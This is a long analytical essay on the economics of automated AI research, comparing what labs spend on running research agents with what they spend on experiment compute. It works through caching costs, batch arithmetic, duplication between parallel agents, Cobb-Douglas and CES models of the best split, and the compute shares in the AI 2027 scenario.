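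If an agent takes 100 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half of them written by the model, the conversation ends up at 100,000 tokens, but the model reads about 5 million along the way. Without caching, the input costs $25 and the output $1.50. Caching reduces the input cost to about $3.10, including cache writes, and leaves the output cost unchanged. If the agent also uses an H100 for 10 hours at $2.50 an hour, caching reduces inference from 51% to 16% of the total cost without changing the research.

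Raw token counts are therefore a poor guide to cost. The 29.1 million tokens that GPT-5.3 Codex used per task would cost about $146 at GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary input price, but $15 if they were all cache reads. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights tokens to account for this. Its agents have a budget of 5 million tokens, in which an output token counts as two tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of one, so an agent could reread almost 50 million cached tokens before running out.

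Developers can also keep the context short. Chen and colleagues start a fresh session for every method, and their agents use a memory file to carry over what they have learned. This probably helps explain how an agent running a leading model could cost only $4 an hour.

### Waiting

An agent's experiments keep costing money while it waits for them to finish. Rank and colleagues publish a trace of Claude Opus 4.5 training a small model to write code. The agent's first training run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through, having used $14 to $17 of GPU time. The agent then cut the training data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 and finished a run in the time remaining. The project's 104 turns cost $4.62 in tokens, so the failed run alone cost at least three times as much as inference for the whole project.

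More reasoning before that run might have saved money, since even doubling the token bill would have cost less than the GPU time the agent wasted.

Long waits can also make the next turn more expensive. OpenAI guarantees that cached text stays available for at least 30 minutes. If an experiment takes longer and the cache expires, the model has to process the whole conversation again. For a 100,000-token conversation, that costs about 63 cents, compared with 5 cents to read it from the cache. The difference is small next to the cost of a large experiment, but it adds up for an agent that runs hundreds of small ones.

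GPUs also sit idle waiting for agents. *TasteVal* gives each agent 40 GPU-hours to use within 120 hours, so an agent that takes the full 120 hours leaves its GPU idle at least two-thirds of the time. At $2 per GPU-hour, the project would cost $80 in GPU time if it paid only for the 40 hours used. Reserving the GPU for all 120 hours would cost $240, and inference would then be a much smaller share of the project's total cost.

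### Why a frontier lab's share would differ

These projects use small models to keep experiments quick and cheap. Wen and colleagues chose models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters partly so that each training run would take less than two hours. Prime Intellect's model has just 124 million. The labs' own tests of automated research can also be small. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's version of the NanoGPT test uses one H100 for less than a day, and in an Anthropic test, agents try to speed up the training of a model on CPUs.

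Results from such small experiments don't always hold up on larger models. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly. Either way, a lab has to run large experiments to find out which small-scale results it can use. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with harder alignment failures, some of which may appear only when a model works on a task for days.

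Prices are another reason, because API prices have to cover staff, model development and some profit as well as the chips that produce the tokens. A lab running its own model pays only for the chips and their running costs. If those came to half the API price, the alignment project's $960 token bill would fall to $480, and the inference share from 74% to 58%. GPU rental prices also include a profit margin, so the correction would be smaller for a lab that owns its chips.

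The size of the experiments matters far more than the margin. Suppose that every experiment in the alignment project took 100 times as much compute and the agents did exactly the same work. Training and evaluating a method would take 100 H200-hours instead of one, for example by using 100 chips for an hour. The GPU bill would rise from $345 to $34,500, while the token bill stayed at $960. In general, if experiments grow by a factor of n, the share becomes K/(K + nE), which here is

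960 / (960 + 34,500) = 2.7%.

So a project that spent almost three-quarters of its money on inference would now spend less than 3% on it. The share would be 22% if experiments were only 10 times larger, and 0.3% if they were 1,000 times larger.

A hundredfold increase is modest by frontier-lab standards. Training compute grows roughly with the size of the model times the amount of text, so a hundredfold increase could mean a model 10 times larger trained on 10 times as much text. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, and 100 H200s running for an hour at a quarter of that speed perform about 9 × 10^19 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations, the upper limit Kaplan gives for most of the Claude models released in 2026, is about a million times larger.

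A lab would test only the most promising ideas at larger scales. It could test all 150 methods at the original scale for $345, repeat the best 10 at 100 times the scale for $2,300, and then try the winner at 10,000 times the scale for $23,000. Inference would still be only 3.6% of the total, because the single largest run costs far more than all the smaller ones combined. The SkyPilot agent used a small version of this approach without being prompted, screening ideas on H100s and rerunning the most promising on the faster H200s.

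The assumption that agents do the same work is less realistic. When an experiment costs $230 instead of $2.30, it makes sense to spend longer designing it and studying the results. Larger experiments also need more complicated code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, agents need more tokens to solve tasks that take people longer, although the trend varies a lot between tasks. A lab also has many agents working on things other than experiments, so its overall inference share could be much higher than 2.7%. Anthropic's figure of 12% for one week in July may indicate this.

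But agents would have to do far more thinking to keep inference's share of the cost at 74%. Tokens cost $6.40 per method in the original project, and that would have to rise to $640 for a $230 experiment. At GPT-5.6 Sol's output price, $640 buys about 21 million tokens, or around 43 working days of human thought by Chan and colleagues' central estimate of half a million tokens a day. That seems like much more thinking than anyone would want for each experiment.

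In an experiment closer to a lab's real work, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. They let it create training data but not new training methods, so that each attempt would be quick and cheap. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. If Sonnet 5 also cost $4 an hour, inference cost $240 in total, or less than $5 per solution. Inference could then reach 74% of the total cost only if training and testing each version of Opus 4.8 cost less than $1.70, the price of about 44 minutes on a single H200.

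## How much research work does a given amount of inference buy?

A lab that gives more chips to its agents can run more of them, make each one think faster, or let each one think for longer. The same chips yield very different amounts of research depending on which it chooses.

### From chips to copies

Loading a model's weights for the next token takes a chip as long for one agent as for hundreds. Labs therefore run many agents in a batch, so that each pass through the weights gives every agent one token. The agents in a batch are copies of the same model, each with its own conversation. Each copy also has a KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far, and the chip has to load all the caches on every pass too. This gives

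tokens per second per copy = bandwidth / (W + B × C)

where W is the size of the weights, B is the number of copies in the batch and C is the size of one cache. Total output is B times as much. A larger batch shares the loading of the weights among more copies, but it slows each of them down, and memory limits how many caches fit.

Dean works this out for 1,000 of the inference chips projected for 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and can load 720 TB a second. The model takes up 5 TB, with 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each. Dean reserves another 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. That is enough for 440 copies, each using an average of 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens of context.

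With the whole model on every chip, each pass loads 16 TB, so a chip can do 45 passes a second. The 1,000 chips then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 19.8 million tokens a second in total.

To get the fastest copies, Dean spreads the model over 10 chips that load their parts at the same time, and cuts the batch to 10 copies. Each pass loads 5.3 TB at ten times the bandwidth, so each copy gets 1,350 tokens a second. But the 1,000 chips now run only 1,000 copies, which together produce 1.35 million tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times faster cuts total output by a factor of 15, because 10 copies share each loading of the weights instead of 440, and the chips must load 530 GB per token, up from 36 GB.

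Less extreme speeds reduce total output by much less. For early 2027, Dean expects the lab to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips, which is the 6% of its compute that the scenario assigns to agents. The formula gives the same speed when 300 copies share a model spread over four chips. Each copy is then five times as fast as in the slowest arrangement, and total output is only 13% lower.

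| Arrangement on 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second | Human workdays of tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 3.4 million |
| Dean's expected mix, early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million | 3.0 million |
| Few fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | 230,000 |

The last column uses Chan and colleagues' estimate of half a million tokens for a researcher's working day. It also assumes the copies never wait for an experiment.

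### Checking the assumptions against 2026

NVIDIA already sells hardware in this class, though as a rack of 72 GPUs instead of a single chip. Its Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of memory and 1,400 TB a second of bandwidth, so Dean's chip has most of the rack's memory and about half its bandwidth. By Dean's method, 1,000 of these racks could run about 556,000 copies, each at 74 tokens a second.

Epoch AI compared its model of inference with 111 test runs and found that the systems tested achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth. But providers can use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples generation speed, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

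Dean's calculation covers memory and bandwidth but leaves out arithmetic, which matters when there are many copies. A model that uses all 10 trillion parameters for every token needs about 20 trillion operations per token. At 19,800 tokens a second, that is four times what a chip worth 100 H100s can do at 16-bit precision. Switching to 4-bit arithmetic could make up the difference, but only if the chip ran at its theoretical peak. At the 65% of peak that Epoch AI found in practice, the 1,000 chips would produce about 13 million tokens a second, and running at maximum speed would reduce total output by a factor closer to 10 than 15. Many current models avoid this limit by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's estimates, uses 32 billion out of 1 trillion.

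Any figure for the size of the leading models is a guess. Thompson, who tracks model sizes, lists an estimate for GPT-5.5 that Bojie Li at Pine AI inferred from how many facts the model can recall. The central figure is 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 trillion to 28.7 trillion. So Dean's 10 trillion is plausible but could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

The 20,000-token context looks short for a research agent. Epoch AI puts the average coding request at about 25,000 tokens, but long sessions reach several hundred thousand, and the latest GPT and Claude models accept about a million. If the average were 100,000 tokens and each token took as much cache as Dean assumes, the chips could run only 88,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, and total output would fall by four-fifths.

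Better compression makes up for much of this. Kimi K2.6 needs about 33 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 1.25 megabytes in Dean's calculation. Even if a model ten times larger needed ten times as much cache per token, Dean's 25 GB would hold about 76,000 tokens.

The conversion into human workdays is much less certain than the hardware figures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At 3 million tokens an hour, an eight-hour day would take 24 million, about 50 times Chan and colleagues' figure. Much of the difference is probably repeated input, which takes little compute to read from a cache, but the last column of the table could still be far too high.

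OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at the same time to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down. They produced about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours, an average of 41 tokens a second per agent. This average is rough because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through, but it is close to the ordinary speed of commercial models. OpenAI therefore seems to have relied more on running many copies than on running fast ones.

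Chan and colleagues' conversion puts the run's output at about 1,000 years of human work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI executives, the run cost millions of dollars. In theory, about 21 of Dean's chips could have generated the tokens.

### What speed costs, and when it helps

Customers can already pay to run a model faster. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed. For Claude Fable 5.2, it raises the price of a million output tokens from $40 to $80. OpenAI offers the same maximum speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol, also at twice the standard price.

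If those prices reflect the chip time used, fast mode halves the total output of a given set of chips. Each copy generates 2.5 times as many tokens a second, so the chips can run only a fifth as many copies. That is a much worse trade-off than Dean's middle arrangement, perhaps because the price includes a premium that customers in a hurry will pay.

Faster thinking shortens only the time an agent spends thinking. In Athanor, where agents spent 87% of their time waiting, making them think 2.5 times as fast would have cut the campaign's length by about 8%, and even instant thinking would have cut it by only 13%. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and fast mode for interactive work. Speed should help more in research like the Navier–Stokes proof, where thinking takes most of the time.

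### Why twice the copies don't do twice the research

Doubling all of a factory's inputs can at least double its output. Research is different because finding the same idea twice is worth little more than finding it once, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate ideas because they share the same biases. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reviews evidence that model-written ideas cluster in narrow regions. If so, adding agents may not add much variety.

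Shared notes don't fully prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents rewrote a software library in assembly code and could see each other's attempts and notes. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second versions didn't improve the best score. In one case, both agents had started before either attempt was visible. In the other, one agent had claimed the feature in the notes, but its teammate would have seen the claim only by rereading the right note.

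Some steps also have to happen in order. A training run is a long chain of computations, each depending on earlier ones, and researchers often need the run's result before they can choose the next experiment. More copies of Agent 3 in Athanor would still have had to wait for a training run to find out whether their fixes worked.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one long-running agent with four separate agents that split the same total budget. The four agents did better on three of four tasks, improving the average result by 10% to 21%. They brought no gain on the fourth task, training a small language model, which was the most like AI research.

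Copies seem to help most when a lab uses them in bursts. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that eight runs of the same agent on one problem got stuck at scores ranging from 68 to 100, and that each run mostly kept refining similar solutions. They then tried launching four copies, continuing only the best one, and later branching again from its files with a fresh conversation. Over 13 tasks with equal budgets, this method scored 0.78 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs.

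Dividing up the work helps too. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote GPU code that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code from agents exploring independently. Agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles did worse than those with both in every comparison. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI similarly encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches and later passed the most useful insights between them.

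Forecasters usually represent all these losses with a single exponent. The AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress from the group behind AI 2027, raises coding labour to the power 0.5 by default, so four times as much parallel labour counts as twice as much, and 100 times as much counts as 10 times as much.

This can reverse the ranking in Dean's calculation if the exponent applies to the number of copies while speed counts in full. The slow arrangement has 440 times as many copies as the fast one, but they count as only 21 times as many. The fast copies are 30 times as fast, so the fast arrangement gets about 1.4 times as much done as the slow one, with 93% fewer tokens. Dean's expected mix beats both, with 2.1 times the output of the slow arrangement.

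The result depends heavily on the exponent. The slow and fast arrangements tie at 0.56, and at 0.7 the slow arrangement is more than twice as good. The experiments above can't determine the exponent, because they held spending fixed instead of adding agents. Counting speed in full also overstates the value of fast copies in any project that spends most of its time waiting for experiments.

Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent can be right for very large numbers of agents, because it implies that enough agents could make progress arbitrarily fast. He expects a ceiling on how many can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and combining their work improve. He suggests looking for this ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun and measuring their progress over a fixed period. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

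### Letting each agent think for longer

AISI tested how agents' performance changes with the number of tokens they can use. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated that a leading model with 2.5 million tokens has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a human about 2 hours. Using 20 times as many tokens, 50 million, raised that task length to about 14 hours, or about seven times as long.

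Some tasks seem to require a minimum token budget. No model that AISI tested could complete a simulated cyberattack that takes an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Thirty copies working separately with a million tokens each would presumably all have failed. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones do. For one recent model behind the frontier, the same 20-fold increase raised the feasible task length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

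The gains from more inference depend on whether an agent can check its work. Software and cybersecurity agents can run their code and see whether it works. Models get little or no such feedback on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, and every model stopped improving there within its usual budget.

AI research falls in between, since agents can check their ideas, but often only by running an expensive experiment. In METR's NanoGPT runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, however much they spent. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same additional speedup, at least into the thousands of dollars. But with up to $10,000 per run, Claude Opus 4.8 made training only about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 only about 1% faster. METR estimates that people achieve a 1% speedup for roughly $2,500 of labour, so $10,000 of human labour would buy about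 4%. Most of the agents' spending went on experiments, so the curve measures the returns to K and E together.

An agent with a larger budget doesn't necessarily reason more about each proposal, either. Tan and colleagues found that as a session grew longer, the reasoning behind each proposal dropped to a third of its initial length or less. The single agent went from editing about 100 lines of code at a time to editing a few. On a task to optimise code for a simulated chip, two-thirds of its spending went on turns that produced nothing to test.

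*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a similar narrowing. An agent that found a helpful change in the first hour would often spend the rest of the run adjusting learning rates and random seeds around it.

Part of this waste is easy to avoid. Tan and colleagues took agents that had stalled and let them make 30 more proposals each. Agents that continued as before improved their best score by 1.4% to 1.9%. Agents that restarted with only their best solution and an empty memory improved it by 4.5% to 9.2%, at 51% to 62% of the cost. So the value of extra tokens depends partly on the software that manages the agent, and a model can sometimes still find better solutions after its agent has stalled.

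### What another unit of K adds

A lab that gives its agents five times as many chips could run five times as many copies, which would count as about 2.2 times the labour under the AI Futures Model's default. Or, if chip costs follow fast-mode prices, it could run the same number of copies 2.5 times as fast. The two options look almost equally good only if we ignore the experiments the lab has to run.

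Five times as many copies will propose up to five times as many experiments, but the lab can run fewer than before if it took the extra chips from experiment compute. Faster copies don't need more experiments for each project, but they soon end up waiting for those experiments to finish. More copies are therefore most useful when the lab has spare experiment compute and many separate questions to investigate, while faster copies are most useful when experiments are short or the work is mostly reasoning.

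Longer thinking adds the least demand on E, because an agent can study existing results more closely or plan the next run more carefully without using more GPU time. But it doesn't always help. On PostTrainBench, which holds the experiment budget fixed, higher reasoning effort helped GPT-5.3 Codex but not GPT-5.1 Codex Max. A lab that is short of experiments has good reason to try longer thinking before adding copies, but it would have to measure the gain for each new model.

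## Which split gets the most research out of a fixed amount of compute?

A lab gets the most research from a fixed number of chips when one more chip would add the same amount of research whether it ran agents or experiments. If a chip would add more in one use, the lab gains by moving a chip there from the other. Both uses have diminishing returns, so each move narrows the difference until moving another chip no longer helps.

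To write this down, let C be the lab's research chips, with K + E = C, and let R be the research they produce. Moving one chip from E to K changes R by about

∂R/∂K − ∂R/∂E

At the best split, the research gained by running agents on one more chip equals the research lost by taking that chip from experiments. The agents' average contribution doesn't determine this split, because they might have produced most of a lab's good ideas even if running them on one more chip would add almost nothing.

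The rule has one exception. If even the first chip of agents adds less than the experiments it displaces, the best K is zero.

### Trying the rule on one agent

*TasteVal* comes close to testing this. It compares two versions of an AI researcher running on Claude Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning effort. One version could go idle while it waited for an experiment. The other had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The extra thinking made the agent 1.38 times as compute-efficient, meaning it needed about 72% as much GPU time to reach the same score. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there could be no true effect. The extra thinking also raised the total cost of a run by 53%.

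Judging from the other costs in the paper, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 a run. At the paper's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would buy 56 GPU-hours on top of the original 40, for a total of 2.4 times the original experiment compute. The extra thinking was equivalent to only 1.38 times. If tokens really cost half their list price, the same resources would still bring the total to 1.7 times the original. This agent was probably already thinking enough, and the extra money would have done more if spent on experiments.

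On a single chip, 2.4 times the GPU time also takes 2.4 times as long, so a lab in a hurry might still prefer the thinking.

### What spending shares reveal

The same rule, applied to dollars, lets Cunningham and colleagues work backwards from a lab's spending shares to how much each input matters. Suppose research effort R depends on amounts X of several inputs (staff, experiment compute and research inference), each with a price p. The cheapest way to reach a given R has

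p = μ × ∂R/∂X

for every input, where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. Multiplying both sides by X gives the spending on that input, μ × (∂R/∂X) × X. Now assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles R. A theorem of Euler's then says that the terms (∂R/∂X) × X add up to R, which makes total spending μR. Dividing one by the other gives the input's share of spending:

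share = (∂R/∂X) × X / R

The right-hand side is the input's elasticity, the percentage by which R rises when the lab has 1% more of the input.

Assuming constant returns here does not make the model less general, because research effort has no natural unit. We can account for diminishing returns to effort as a whole in the next step, where effort turns into better algorithms.

Chips cost the same however a lab uses them, so the result also applies to shares of chips. If Anthropic's inference share was about 14% in the July week it reported on, and the company divided its chips well, 1% more K would have added about a sixth as much research effort as 1% more E.

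The cost-share rule also gives a rough idea of how large K's share of R&D spending must be for better models to sustain an acceleration by themselves. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, does about as much for research as 15% to 30% more K. In their rough calibration, AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each point raised research effort by at least 15%. Together, these figures imply that K would need to be at least half of all R&D spending if a point is worth 30% more K, and nearly all of it if a point is worth 15%. The 15% to 30% range comes from older models and from two studies with different tasks, so I wouldn't rely on the exact threshold.

 

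The rule assumes that labs spend well. When they don't, the shares still reflect what the lab believes each input is worth, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. But an input's price may not reflect how hard it is to get. A research manager might expect twice the researchers to bring 1.5 times the progress, and twice the chips to bring 1.18 times. Those guesses imply elasticities of about 0.58 and 0.24, so the lab should spend almost two and a half times as much on staff as on chips. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing models. The manager could be wrong, or good researchers could be hard to find and slow to train at any salary. In the second case, spending shares would understate how much staff matter.

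The problem for K is timing. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding inference rose 100-fold in six months, and a lab whose spending changes that fast may well not have found the best amount yet.

### When the best share doesn't depend on the agents

Getting an actual number out of the rule takes a formula for R. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = K^a × E^b

Here 1% more K always raises research by a%, and 1% more E always raises it by b%. If s is the inference share, then K = sC and E = (1 − s)C, so

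R = C^(a+b) × s^a × (1 − s)^b

Raising s a little increases the K term at a proportional rate of a/s and shrinks the E term at a rate of b/(1 − s). The two balance when a/s = b/(1 − s), which gives

s = a/(a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the best inference share is 30%. These exponents are illustrative, because nobody has measured them at a lab.

The best split doesn't depend on how good the agents are. If each chip of agents did 100 times as much work, K would become 100K in the formula, and R would be about four times as large (100^0.3) at every split, so the curve would still peak at 30%.

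| Inference share | Research lost compared with the best split | Chips of E worth as much as one more chip of K |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 42 |
| 10% | 14% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 3% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0% | 1 |
| 40% | 2% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 17% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 64% | 0.05 |

A lab that gives agents between 20% and 40% of its compute loses at most 3% of the research it would get at the best share, 30%, so it doesn't need to know a and b very precisely. If it doubles the agents' share to 60%, it loses only 17%. At 90%, it has three times as many agents as at 30% but runs a seventh of the experiments. Tripling K multiplies research by 1.39 and cutting E to a seventh multiplies it by 0.26, so the lab gets 36% of the research it would get at the best share.

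The best share of compute for agents depends only on the ratio of a to b. If both exponents were half as large, the best share would still be 30%, but a lab that gave agents 90% would lose 40% of its research instead of 64%. Duplication between agents lowers a but not b, so a lab that ignored it would run too many agents. For example, if research labour has an exponent of 0.6, the AI Futures Model's default penalty for parallel work reduces a to 0.3.

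The same reasoning applies to other ways of dividing compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* covers the split between training a model and running it. If ten times more training compute lets a developer use ten times less inference compute for the same performance, the developer generally minimizes total compute by using equal amounts for each. If about three times more training compute were enough for the same tenfold reduction, training would have twice the exponent of inference and should get two-thirds of the compute.

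### When better agents need fewer chips

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily agents can replace experiments. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function makes this an adjustable parameter, the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma). Agents and experiments are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu use a CES function of research labour and experiment compute. Write g for the work that agents do per chip, so that they supply gK of labour, and w for the weight on experiments. Then

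R = [(1 − w) × (gK)^ρ + w × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

To find the best split, set the marginal value of a chip equal in both uses. A common factor cancels, leaving

(1 − w) × g^ρ × K^(ρ−1) = w × E^(ρ−1)

Collecting K and E on one side gives

(K/E)^(1−ρ) = ((1 − w)/w) × g^ρ

Since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, raising both sides to the power σ gives

K/E = ((1 − w)/w)^σ × g^(σ−1)

The exponent on g is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1, so the same improvement in agents can either lower or raise the best share of compute to spend on running them. The table starts from g = 1 with equal weights, where the best share is 50% for any σ.

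| σ | Best inference share, g = 1 | g = 10 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Suppose σ is 0.5 and a lab uses 50 of its 100 chips to run agents and the other 50 to run experiments. If g rises to 100 and the lab keeps this split, its agents do 100 times as much work, but research only doubles because experiments still have only 50 chips. Moving 41 chips from agents to experiments raises research to 3.3 times its starting level. The agents on the remaining nine chips still do 18 times as much work as the agents on the original 50 did.

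If σ is 2, agents can make up for missing experiments, so the lab should move almost every chip to agents. That would give 50 times the original research, compared with 30 times if the split stayed at 50%.

A higher g means that a chip of agents does more, which is a reason to run more of them. But it also makes agents' work more plentiful compared with experiments, so each extra unit of that work is worth less. The second effect is larger if agents' work and experiments are complements, the first is larger if they are substitutes, and the two cancel exactly with Cobb-Douglas. The evidence on σ doesn't settle which case labs are in. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are 2.58 and roughly zero, and the figure of 0.7 that Forethought discusses comes from American manufacturing.

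Improvements in research taste have the opposite effect. *TasteVal* treats taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so doubling an agent's taste has the same effect as doubling its GPU time for experiments. In the formula, a taste multiplier t replaces E with tE and g with g/t. The best model in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the human experts. If a 100-fold rise in g came with a 2.3-fold rise in t, the best share at σ = 0.5 would drop to 13% instead of 9%.

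### Adding human researchers

In the past, labs ran almost no agents because people did the thinking, without chips. Taken literally, the formula gives an absurd result for that period. With σ = 0.5 and agents a hundredth as productive as at g = 1, it implies that a lab should have used 91% of its research chips to run agents.

Whitfill and Wu add people by writing research labour as H + gK, where H is the work of the human staff and g converts chips of agents into the same units. Agents now have to compete with labour the lab already has. Going back to the Cobb-Douglas example, let x be the fraction of the lab's research chips on which agents could match the entire human staff. Setting the marginal values equal gives a best share of

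s = (a − bx)/(a + b)

or zero if that is negative. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, this is 0.3 − 0.7x. If agents need more than 43% of the chips to match the staff, the lab shouldn't run any. Once they need only 10%, the best share is 23%, and as x approaches zero it approaches the original 30%.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines a milestone, the "Automated Coder", in similar terms. An Automated Coder could replace all of an AI project's human coders, without loss of productivity, while using 5% of the project's compute. If agents could do this for all research labour on 5% of research compute, the best inference share in the example would be 26.5%. The best share for an Automated Coder would be lower if people still had to choose the experiments.

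Near the threshold, modest improvements in agents can greatly increase the best share. If the share of the chips that agents need to match the staff falls from 42.5% to 10%, agents become about four times as productive, but the best share rises 92-fold, from 0.25% to 23%. So OpenAI's 100-fold rise doesn't require agents to have become nearly 100 times better. It could also just mean that the company was slow to start using them.

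When labour and experiments are complements, the best share of compute for agents rises and then falls as the agents improve. Suppose a lab has 100 chips and staff who do 100 units of work, and that labour and experiments have equal weight and σ = 0.5. At g = 1, where agents do one unit of work per chip, moving a chip to agents adds 1% to labour and takes 1% from experiments, so the lab breaks even. As g increases, the best share climbs to about 17% at g = 6, then falls to 8% at g = 100 and 3% at g = 1,000. A lab could therefore be right to expand its agents' share of compute quickly this year and shrink it later, even if the agents keep improving.

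The analysis above assumes that an agent can replace a person on any task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do, and assumes the lab assigns people and agents to tasks in the way that produces the most research. Suppose agents supply ten times as much work as people but can do only half the tasks. With the paper's value for how well one task substitutes for another, 1% more agent work raises total research labour by only 0.19%, because the tasks left to people limit the total. In the Cobb-Douglas example, that would cut the best inference share to about 7%. If agents could do 90% of the tasks, 1% more agent work would raise research labour by 0.89%, and the best inference share would be 28%.

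Once agents can do about 91% of tasks, being able to do more makes no difference in this example. There would be so little agent labour for each task that people would do better to return to some of the automated tasks, and total labour would then be the sum of human and agent labour, as Whitfill and Wu assume. A lab deciding how many chips to give its agents therefore needs to know both which tasks they can't do and how much compute they need for the rest.

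### Best by when?

These formulas maximise research at a single moment. Labs also have to train the models they release, which makes it hard to define the best split. A developer of the AI Futures Model considered having the model divide compute optimally, but got stuck on how to define "optimally".

Suppose a lab wants the most capable model it can have by the end of the year, measured by effective compute. Its best plan is to use all its compute for research at first, then switch all of it to training. Research after the switch would come too late to improve the model, and training before it would use worse methods. The lab would therefore do no research in the last weeks of the year. If the deadline were two years away, it would still be doing research this December. Real labs have no single deadline, so any schedule of deadlines used to model their choices would be somewhat artificial.

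One way around this is to set aside a constant amount of compute for training. This amount is the lab's total chips multiplied by the fraction in its largest training cluster and by the fraction of the year that the cluster spends on models for release. A lab with a million H100e, 40% of it in that cluster and used for such models for a quarter of the year, would set aside 100,000 H100e. Subtracting this and the chips that serve customers from the total leaves the research compute, which the lab can split using the rule above.

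But the lab also chooses the size of the cluster and the length of the run. A longer run adds training compute, but it mostly uses the methods the lab had when the run began. Finding the best combination of run length, cluster size and research split means keeping track of decisions made months apart. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the allocation of compute among all its roles to future research.

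Whitfill and Wu avoid the difficulty by splitting the lab's problem in two. In the first part, the lab decides how much research effort to make at each point in time and how much compute to use for training and inference. In the second, it finds the cheapest mix of people and experiment compute for that level of effort. They could leave K out of the second part because they assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, but K belongs there once agents do research.

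An experiment that takes three weeks can't inform a training run that starts in two, but agents could still use those two weeks to reanalyse old results or speed up the training code. So a lab might want to spend a larger share of its compute on inference close to a deadline than just after a launch, even if its agents and σ haven't changed.

The rule also assumes that a lab can move a chip between agents and experiments without losing anything, but some chips suit inference better than training. A lab with a mix of chips should first give agents the ones that are relatively best at inference, then apply the rule to the chips that could reasonably go to either use.

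Whatever its goal, a lab can check a proposed split by asking how many chips it would have to add to experiments to keep research progressing at the same rate if it took one chip away from the agents. At the best split, this exchange rate is one. The AI Futures Model assigns fixed fractions of compute to each use. The developer who considered optimising those fractions suggested plotting the exchange rate over the course of a forecast, and guessed that it would not stay at one.

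## What split does the AI 2027 scenario assume?

AI 2027 is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AIs to speed up its own AI research. In the scenario's April 2025 compute forecast, Dean divided the leading company's compute by judgement, without an optimising formula. Agents get 1% of the total in 2024 and 6% throughout 2027, while experiments rise from 4% to 35%.

| Period | Total compute (H100e) | Agents (K) | Experiments (E) | Training runs | Synthetic data | Customers | Inference share, K/(K+E) |
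|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 1% | 4% | 40% | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 2025 | 1 million | 3% | 5% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 2026 | 4 million | 4% | 6% | 40% | 20% | 28% | 40% |
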